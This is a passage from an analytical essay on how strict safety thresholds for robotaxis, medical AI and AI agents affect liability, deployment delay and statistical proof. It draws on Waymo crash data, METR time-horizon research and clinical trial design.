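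Answers to a short hypothetical story are weak evidence of what courts will do. Real jurors hear from both sides and receive instructions from a judge, and most claims settle before trial. Still, it's possible to work out how much safer a car would have to be to make up for extra blame:

expected damages per mile = crashes per mile × chance of having to pay × average payment

Suppose a robotaxi company is twice as likely as a human driver to have to pay after a crash, and pays three times as much when it does. Its cars would need to crash one-sixth as often per mile as human drivers to keep damages per mile at the human level. No statute requires that crash rate, but if the cars fell short of it, an insurer would have to charge more to cover the extra damages.

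So far, insurance records suggest the opposite for Waymo. A study cited by the Department for Transport found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than the overall driving population. At that rate, the average payment would have to be 12.5 times as large for Waymo's claims to cost as much per mile as those of human drivers. The study used data from Waymo, and a few very large awards could still change the cost comparison.

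Insurers also charge for uncertainty. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a companion to the consultation paper of the same title, summarizes 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, nine of them from insurance organizations. Many respondents wanted the safety principles to define acceptable levels of risk for insurers. One noted that premiums for electric cars had risen partly because insurers lacked data. A new robotaxi company may therefore pay more for insurance than Waymo even if its cars are just as safe.

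Fear of lawsuits can stop a product that regulators allow. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes a case involving jaw implants. After one implant maker went bankrupt in 1990, patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had only supplied the polymer. DuPont stopped selling materials to any maker of permanent implants, and about 60% of polymer suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to supply implant makers. Makers of sound heart valves and pacemakers also faced shortages. A supplier of chips or sensors for autonomous machines could make the same decision if those sales were a small part of its revenue.

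### Why medical clearance sets a lower bar

Developers bring most medical AI programs to the US market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the programs are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. That earlier device is usually also software that assists a doctor, so the comparison may involve no human baseline. For riskier devices, the FDA requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which isn't defined as a multiple of human performance either.

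When researchers compare a program with doctors, they often test for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cancers and the margin is 2 percentage points. The program passes if the trial shows, at the chosen level of confidence, that it misses less than 12%. A program that missed 11% could pass a large enough trial, even though its safety multiple would be only 0.9.

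The FDA set fixed targets for the first autonomous diagnostic system it authorized, a program that checks for diabetic eye disease. The program had to detect more than 85% of cases and clear more than 82.5% of people without the disease. In its trial, it achieved about 87% and 91%. The targets set a minimum accuracy but didn't require the program to make far fewer errors than doctors.

Doctors may want more than this because they remain responsible for the patient. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI program had flagged the abnormality than if the program had missed it too. If a program raises many false alarms, a radiologist must therefore either investigate every alarm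 or risk a lawsuit for dismissing a real one.

Liability can also make doctors more eager to adopt a device. According to Brookings, medical device patenting fell in US states that limited doctors' liability, especially in fields with the most malpractice claims. One explanation is that doctors who worry about lawsuits want tools that prevent mistakes. The same worry could increase demand for an AI program that catches errors, even though it makes hospitals reluctant to let the program work alone.

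Hospitals and patients can raise the safety standard for a product even when its manufacturer has done nothing wrong. In 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT scans. The FDA found that the scanner makers had broken no rules, and the courts cleared them because the errors came mainly from how hospitals had configured the machines. Manufacturers still added dose displays and alerts, then brought back a slower imaging method that could cut radiation by as much as 80% to 90% in some uses.

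FDA clearance doesn't oblige Medicare or private insurers to pay for a program, and they have little reason to pay for one that only matches a doctor if the doctor still has to read every scan. They may want evidence that the program improves patients' health or saves money, which a non-inferiority trial on accuracy doesn't provide.

### Who gains from a stricter rule

In Boston in 2025, the Teamsters union supported a proposal to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. Like the rules that Minneapolis later passed, this would have preserved a job in each car however rarely the cars crashed. The union openly gave job losses as a reason, along with public safety. Supporters of driverless cars often suspect that unions and competitors talk about safety to protect their income, but in this case the union stated that motive itself.

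*Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that Britain's GMB union called for a slower rollout in September 2026, on the day that the British company Wayve began carrying robotaxi passengers with safety drivers on board. The union wanted time to plan for the effect on taxi and private hire drivers. Retraining or compensation might address that concern.

Other groups have a financial interest in safety rules without opposing the technology. Salisbury reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry, which awards qualifications to vehicle technicians, objected that Britain's draft principles set no competence requirements for people who repair and recalibrate driverless cars. Mandatory qualifications would probably bring the institute business, but its objection may still be sound, because a badly calibrated sensor can cause a crash.

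Developers have an interest in the standard too. In the British consultation, industry respondents argued that a requirement above careful and competent driving would be unrealistic and impossible to measure. A lower threshold would also let developers start selling rides sooner. One way to test either side's argument is to ask what evidence would change its position. Someone concerned only with crashes should be able to name a safety record they would accept. Wanting a driver in every car regardless of its record implies a goal other than preventing crashes.

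## How a stricter threshold turns into a delay

The British government opposed a standard above careful and competent driving partly because it would delay driverless cars. How long such a delay lasts depends on how quickly the cars are becoming safer. If a system's rate of harm falls exponentially, then

h(t) = h₀ × e^(−rt)

where h₀ is the rate of harm today, t is time in years and r is the learning rate. Raising the required safety multiple by a factor of k adds this many years:

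delay = ln(k) ÷ r

Each doubling of the threshold delays deployment by one halving time, the time the rate of harm takes to fall by half.

If we assume, for illustration, that harm halves every two years, moving the threshold from human parity to five times as safe adds a delay of 4.6 years. Moving it from 10% fewer crashes to 90% fewer raises the required safety multiple ninefold, from 1.1 to 10, and adds 6.3 years.

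| Change in threshold | Years added if harm halves every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity to 2 times as safe | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Parity to 5 times as safe | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 10% fewer crashes to 90% fewer | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.7 |

Going from 10 times as safe to 20 takes as long as going from parity to twice as safe, though it prevents far fewer crashes. Under the formula, some disagreements about the threshold also appear to matter little. With a two-year halving time, raising the multiple from 4 to 5 adds about eight months. These figures cover only the time needed to reach the threshold, and a company may then have to drive many more miles to prove it has done so.

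*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from about 30,000 to 60,000 in four years, or about 19% a year. A disengagement is a moment in testing when the car stops driving itself and the safety driver takes control. If miles per crash rose at the same rate, a fivefold threshold would add 9.3 years. But disengagements are a poor substitute for crashes, because their frequency also depends on how cautious the safety drivers are and how difficult the routes are.

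### When safety comes from experience

Developers improve their systems partly by finding out what goes wrong on the road, so it may be more realistic to relate harm to miles driven than to years. A common form for such a learning curve is a power law:

h = c × E^(−b)

Here E is accumulated experience, c is a constant, and b describes how strongly harm responds to experience. Making the threshold k times as strict multiplies the experience needed by k^(1/b). A threshold five times as strict therefore requires 25 times the experience if b = 0.5, and 625 times if b = 0.25.

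Waymo's record leaves b uncertain. Over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a multiple of 5, according to a study cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By 271.3 million miles, 38 times the experience, the multiple was 5.6, only about 12% higher. Taken at face value, this gives a b of about 0.03, which would put a fivefold improvement out of reach. However, the early figure is based on far fewer crashes, the human benchmarks may differ, and Waymo had moved into new areas. Its cars could have improved a great deal without much change in the average.

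If experience grows exponentially, the power law reduces to the first formula. Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025, and its total was doubling about every nine months in the first half of 2026. With b = 0.5, harm would halve every 18 months, and a threshold five times as strict would add about three and a half years. But Waymo's mileage grew that fast because regulators let it carry passengers.

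### The deployment trap

A company may need experience to reach the threshold, but need permission to deploy before it can get that experience. Suppose its cars match human drivers after 10 million miles and b is 0.5. To become five times as safe, they need another 240 million miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a fleet of that size could finish in about 14 months. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that Waymo covered 4.1 million miles in supervised testing in California from 2015 to 2019. At that pace, 240 million miles would take almost 300 years.

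A company can test faster by hiring more safety drivers, but it must pay a driver for every car while earning little or nothing from fares. A strict threshold therefore favors companies that have a lot of money or another way to collect miles, such as selling a driver-assistance system that customers supervise for free.

Supervised miles expose a system to real traffic, but they are weaker evidence of its safety than driverless miles. In the California tests, Waymo had 15 crashes per million miles and Cruise had 67, compared with about 4.4 for ordinary passenger cars. These rates don't show that the software was worse than a human driver, because safety drivers prevented some crashes, and the test cars were stationary in 41% of the crashes that occurred. A good supervised record also doesn't show that a car is ready to drive alone. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving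 Systems* (2024) found that supervised cars crashed about as often as human Uber drivers, while the rates for driverless cars varied between companies.

Simulation can recover some of the missing information. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) combined real collisions from 6.1 million supervised miles with simulated ones that might have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The combined data were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, which Waymo used to track its progress, but serious collisions were too rare for the same analysis.

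Engineers can also replay a known hazard in simulation thousands of times with small variations, to learn more from each mile. It is much harder to simulate a hazard nobody has thought of, or to work out from a simulation how often it occurs on real roads.

Some improvements don't depend on experience. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes separate safety systems that do simple things, such as stopping the car. These systems don't have to rely on machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

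Regulators can also shorten the delay by allowing small fleets once the cars are as safe as human drivers, and requiring a larger safety margin before the fleets expand. Whether that saves lives overall depends on how much harm the early cars do and how much the later ones prevent.

### Reliability and delay for AI agents

People who hand work to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, often set a minimum success rate as their threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

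Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = (1/2)^(t ÷ T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The longest task that it completes with probability p is

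T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For 99% reliability, this gives a time horizon of 1/69 of T₅₀. An agent with a two-hour time horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes. To reach 99% on two-hour tasks, its hazard would have to fall by a factor of 69, which takes 6.1 halvings. Each halving of the hazard doubles the time horizon, so the delay formula can use METR's doubling time as the halving time.

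With the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, the gap between 50% and 99% reliability is about 43 months. METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 after it enlarged its set of tasks. At 89 days, the gap is 18 months, and each further "nine", such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds almost 10 months.

The delay depends on the doubling time, not on the horizon itself, and the doubling time is easier to estimate reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

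Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An agent that is 99% reliable only on two-minute tasks might get through the next few doublings quickly and then slow down.

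A 99% requirement can also be far above the human baseline. People in METR's data succeeded on only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. An agent that succeeded on those tasks 99% of the time would fail one-fiftieth as often.

### How well the constant-hazard model holds up

METR does not publish 99% time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Researchers have to test Ord's model at lower success rates.

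If agents had a constant hazard rate, their 80% horizon would be about a third as long as their 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long, although both horizons doubled at nearly the same rate. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies.

In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard is probably not constant. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra shape parameter, which is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if the agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds. The estimates clustered around 0.6. METR's own logistic curve fits the data about equally well, but the two curves give very different estimates at a 99% success rate.

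| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Delay at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 6.1 | 18 months |
| METR's logistic curve | 1/99 to 1/380 | 6.6 to 8.6 | 19 to 25 months |
| Weibull curve, shape 0.6 | 1/1,160 | 10.2 | 30 months |

Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

All these curves average over tasks that may differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task of that length, it would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on only 1 task in 64. A user who needs 99% reliability might therefore get that reliability immediately on some long tasks but wait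 years for it on others of the same length.

This mixture can make the hazard appear to fall during a task when it doesn't. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when tasks vary in difficulty, success rates at different task lengths can't distinguish a falling hazard from a constant or even a rising one. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If every task had a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of its ordinary time horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a shape of about 1.6.

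With that shape, an agent that now solves a particular task half the time would reach 99% on it in about 11 months, if progress reduces the hazard equally on all tasks. The evidence for a shape above 1 is mixed. In METR's newer data, it was no longer statistically clear for any leading model when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

A shape above 1 could also mean that long tasks are harder from the start. Zhao tested this by giving an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the model was given the correct answer to step 24 and did the remaining steps as a separate task, its error rate fell back to the level for short tasks. Dividing a long job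 into short pieces may therefore raise reliability without a better model, but someone has to check the result between pieces. The experiment used an artificial task, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability more broadly. It ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. It also reworded the instructions and made tools fail. Over that period, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but they still often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next.

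This is compatible with METR's trend, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. An agent that goes from always failing a task to always solving it scores no higher on consistency. Their results do suggest that it will be hard to identify the tasks an agent can be trusted with, because on the general tasks, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

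Benchmark results may also overstate what agents can do at work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with AI companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months at METR's rate, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than METR's rate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

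### Jumps, rare events and harder conditions

The formulas assume steady progress. If a large jump carries a system past a lenient threshold and a strict one on the same day, the stricter threshold adds no delay. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump in early 2026, when the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months. This jump may have been smaller than it looked, since the 95% confidence interval for the new horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

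Rare events can lengthen the delay or make it permanent. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles, a test fleet that drives 4.1 million miles has about a two-in-three chance of never encountering it. Suppose a car never learns to handle such events, and they cause a tenth as much harm per mile as human drivers cause overall, while the car's other harm halves every two years. Going from as safe as a human driver to five times as safe then takes 6.3 years, compared with 4.6 if all harm halved at that rate. The car never becomes ten times as safe, so a regulator who set that threshold expecting a delay of under seven years would be banning the car permanently.

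Harm can also rise when a company moves its system into more difficult conditions. If a car's crash rate triples when it starts driving in snow, and the rate halves every two years, it takes 3.2 years to return to the old rate. The car's safety multiple may fall by less than a factor of three, or even rise, because human drivers also crash more in snow. A regulator who tracks only the crash rate could therefore mistake a move to busier streets for a decline in safety. Tracking only the multiple could lead the regulator to miss a rise in the number of people hurt per mile.

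## What it takes to prove the threshold has been met

A company whose cars have become safe enough must still prove it, and deaths are too rare for a short driving record to show much. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one for about every 7,000 years of driving at an average driver's 13,000 miles a year.

### The rule of three

Suppose crashes of some kind happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is

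P(0) = e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a company needs a record that a car with rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving. The chance that such a car drives n miles with no events is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3. With no events in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to US road deaths. To show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are five times as safe as human drivers would require about 1.4 billion miles without a death, or seven years of driving at the pace Waymo reached in the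 first half of 2026.

These are minimum distances, and one death would raise the first from 275 million miles to 435 million. A very safe car can also fail the test by bad luck. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 1.4 billion miles and would have only a 22% chance of causing none, so it would usually fail to prove a fivefold threshold over that distance.

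### Why a large advantage is easier to prove

A test that allows for some deaths is more realistic. If H is the human rate and the cars reduce it by a fraction A, the distance needed is roughly

n = 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H)

The constant 6.2 gives an 80% chance of proving, with 95% confidence, that the cars are safer. Because A is squared, a small advantage takes far more miles to detect than a large one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles to prove, and a 5% reduction would take 215 billion. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, so the last row of this table uses exact Poisson probabilities, the standard way to model counts of rare events.

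| What the company wants to prove | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Five times as safe, with no events | 1.4 billion | 19 million |
| Safer than humans, if the true reduction is 20% | 11 billion | 161 million |
| Safer than humans, if the true reduction is 80% | 580 million | 8 million |

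In 2016, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*. That distance is too short to draw conclusions about deaths or to detect a small advantage in injuries. But at current rates, Waymo's cars would have about 7 injury crashes in 10 million miles, compared with 38 for human drivers, which is more than enough to show a difference.

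A strict threshold reduces this benefit, because the company must prove that its cars exceed the threshold, not just the human baseline. A car that is really ten times as safe as human drivers would need about 9 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of proving a fivefold reduction in deaths.

### Testing Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death in 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. The best estimate is therefore that they are 19 times as safe as the benchmark. If they were exactly five times as safe, they would have had 11.6 such crashes on average, and the chance of 3 or fewer would be 0.3%, so the record passes a fivefold threshold. If they were exactly ten times as safe, the average would be 5.8, and the chance of 3 or fewer would be 17%. That chance is too high to rule out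 the possibility that they are only ten times as safe, so the record doesn't prove a tenfold threshold.

Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any injury, against 1,024 expected. A fourfold threshold would allow 256, and the record passes easily. A fivefold threshold would allow 205. Cars that only just met that threshold would have 183 or fewer crashes about 7% of the time, so the record falls just short of proving that Waymo's cars meet it.

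| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Best estimate of multiple | Highest multiple proved at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 19 | 7.5 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 5.6 | 4.95 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

All these tests treat the human benchmark as exact. Random variation in the human figures hardly matters, because they cover billions of miles, but a systematic error could change the results. Raising Waymo's estimate of the share of injury crashes that go unreported from 32% to 33% would make the injury figures pass the fivefold test, and lowering it below 16% would make them fail the fourfold test. The airbag figures pass the fourfold test without any correction for unreported crashes, so that result is more secure.

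The result for serious injuries is also sensitive to a few crashes, and three more would have made Waymo fail the fivefold test. Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in March, after 170 million miles, which also implies about 3 crashes. The multiple then rose from about 12 to 19, apparently because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without another serious-injury crash. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that confirms it, and lists it as "unknown" until then, so the most recent count could still rise.

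Three later crashes could add to the count. On July 26, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In September, an SUV crossed three lanes and hit another Waymo head-on, according to The Machine Record's account of the company's federal report. An October entry describes a speeding car in Atlanta that hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it. All three reports mention serious injuries, and Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault. If police confirm all three, and there were no others, the count would double to 6. With the extra miles driven by October, the multiple would be about 12, which would still pass a fivefold threshold but not prove a tenfold one.

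### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test its rate of fatal crashes, and it includes them in its serious-injury figures without reporting them separately. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study of Waymo, found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so there was a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars were no safer. By the rule of three, their true rate could have been as high as 2.7 times the human rate.

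The longer record, covering 271.3 million miles, is more informative. At the human rate in that study, drivers would have had about 6 fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, so at most about 3 were fatal, unless some fatal crashes are still listed as unknown. If at most one was fatal, the record would already show a lower rate than that of human drivers, but even zero would not prove a fivefold reduction.

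Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent many deaths, but the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any new kinds that an automated car might cause.

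A single case can be hard to interpret. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. This death would not appear in Waymo's comparison because Dallas isn't among the five areas it covers.

### Which drivers and which roads

Waymo's benchmark includes everyone who drives in the same areas, whether or not they are sober and alert. This is a reasonable baseline for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but it doesn't show whether they match the careful and competent driver in British law. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of US fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If these factors never overlapped, and none of the crashes would have happened without them, removing them would cut the human fatal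 crash rate by about half. A car ten times as safe as the average driver would then be a little under five times as safe as a sober, alert driver.

Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. But it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Teoh and colleagues regard both baselines as legitimate. The human baseline also changes over time. US traffic deaths per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013, so a car five times as safe as drivers in 1994 would have been only about three times as safe as those in 2013.

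The choice of roads used to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers can reverse the ranking of cities. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

| City | Injury multiple, Waymo's benchmark | Injury multiple, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
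| San Francisco | 10 | 4.1 |
| Phoenix | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A regulator with a fivefold threshold would approve deployment in San Francisco using Waymo's figures, but in Phoenix using the institute's. Chance may explain part of this difference, because the institute's results come from only 5 and 7 injury crashes. But the institute's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is also less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. Waymo's local weighting seems fairer for cars that rarely leave the dense center, although it relies on more modeling.

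Both analyses exclude freeways, where Waymo has too few miles for a comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied occurred on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make injuries less likely, but researchers can't correct for this without knowing how far people drive on each kind of road. Waymo's crashes were also more likely than the human drivers' to happen in the dark. The cities in its comparison get little snow, so its record provides little evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

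Some of the advantage also comes from robotaxis having nobody inside to hurt when they are on their way to a passenger. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of 167 driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Jang's data covered several companies and measured injuries per crash, not per mile. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its cars, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is nearly the same as its reduction in injuries, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of its advantage. Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it out.

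### Checks on the company's figures

Waymo chooses the methods for its safety comparison and employs many of the researchers who worked on it. It has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

Teoh and colleagues started from the same federal crash reports but dealt with under-reporting differently. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They judged that only 22% of the crashes met this standard. Waymo had 64 such driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The human rate was 3.2 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 4.0.

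The institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. Waymo's injury rates for both its cars and human drivers are more than twice as high as the institute's, but the ratio between them is similar. The agreement between two such different methods is reassuring. However, the institute's sample is much smaller, and its interval for injuries runs from about 3 to 9 times as safe. Another seven Waymo crashes had unknown injuries, and counting all of them as injury crashes would lower the institute's estimate from 5.3 to about 3.5 times as safe.

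The study still relied on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions. Jang found that such descriptions can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but a language model used to analyze the companies' accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Counting tows, by contrast, exaggerates how serious robotaxi crashes are, because companies often tow a lightly damaged robotaxi when its sensors no longer work.

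Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting, because people have a financial reason to claim for crashes they never report to the police. The 25.3-million-mile study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that the reductions were 90% and 86% when compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety features. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage. But liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they can fall faster than crashes if other drivers cause most of the remaining ones. NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, says insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can price automated miles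 differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

Outsiders can't calculate a safety multiple for other robotaxi companies because Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors are. In an early San Francisco comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo crashed less often than human drivers and Cruise much more often. The president of IIHS said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

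### When new software resets the evidence

Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware. This gives it a larger sample, but today's cars may be safer or more dangerous than the average. If a regulator counted only miles driven by the current version, Waymo would need about 70 million miles without a serious-injury crash to prove it had met a fivefold threshold. That would take about four months at its recent pace. If major updates came more often than that, no version would qualify.

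Starting from zero after every update is too strict, because engineers test new software before release and most of the code may be unchanged. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, proposes adding the evidence from new miles to whatever confidence people already had. Suppose an update either leaves the car ten times as safe as human drivers or contains a fault that makes it only twice as safe. After 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash, someone who was 90% sure the update was sound would be about 95% sure, while someone who was 50% sure would be 70% sure. The earlier evidence still matters more than the new miles, and a company and its critics may disagree about how strong that earlier evidence is.

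Waymo assembles that evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, which includes test results for each new version. Independent driving tests could supplement it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system demonstrated only 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A short test can reject a system that bad, but it can't distinguish a car four times as safe as a human driver from one five times as safe.

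### Why clinical trials need less evidence

Medical researchers can often prove that a program is safe enough with a few thousand cases, because diagnostic errors are far more common than fatal crashes. Testing for non-inferiority can reduce the number further. Suppose doctors are known to miss 10% of cancers and an AI program actually misses 9%. To have an 80% chance of proving that the program misses fewer than doctors do, researchers would need about 5,400 patients with cancer. If they only had to show that it misses less than 12%, they would need about 670.

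Kalra and Paddock suggest that the same approach could work for cars if people agreed to accept a small possible increase in risk. If the margin allowed up to 20% more deaths than human drivers cause, a car that was actually 20% safer would need to drive about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion. That distance is still enormous because deaths are so rare. A demand for superhuman safety moves the margin the other way, since a fivefold threshold requires proof of at least 80% fewer deaths.

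In medicine, proving that a program meets a strict threshold doesn't necessarily take a large study. If a program missed only 1% of cancers, about 1,000 patients with cancer would be enough to show that it missed less than 2%, and so was at least five times as good as the doctors. Building such a program would be harder. Testing it in routine screening would take many more participants, because few people screened have cancer.

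Trials also avoid many of the disputes about Waymo's benchmark. Researchers can have doctors and the program read the same scans, or assign patients to one or the other at random, as in some trials of AI in mammography. They can keep the software unchanged and fix the sample size and margin in advance. A robotaxi company's record, however, keeps growing. If a regulator checks it every few months and approves the cars the first time they pass, the chance of approving an unsafe fleet is higher than the 5% allowed in a single test. Waymo partly addresses this by publishing its benchmarks in advance and waiting until it has enough miles to detect a difference. A regulator could go further by setting the date and mileage of the test before the cars start driving.

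## How a safety threshold changes the adoption curve

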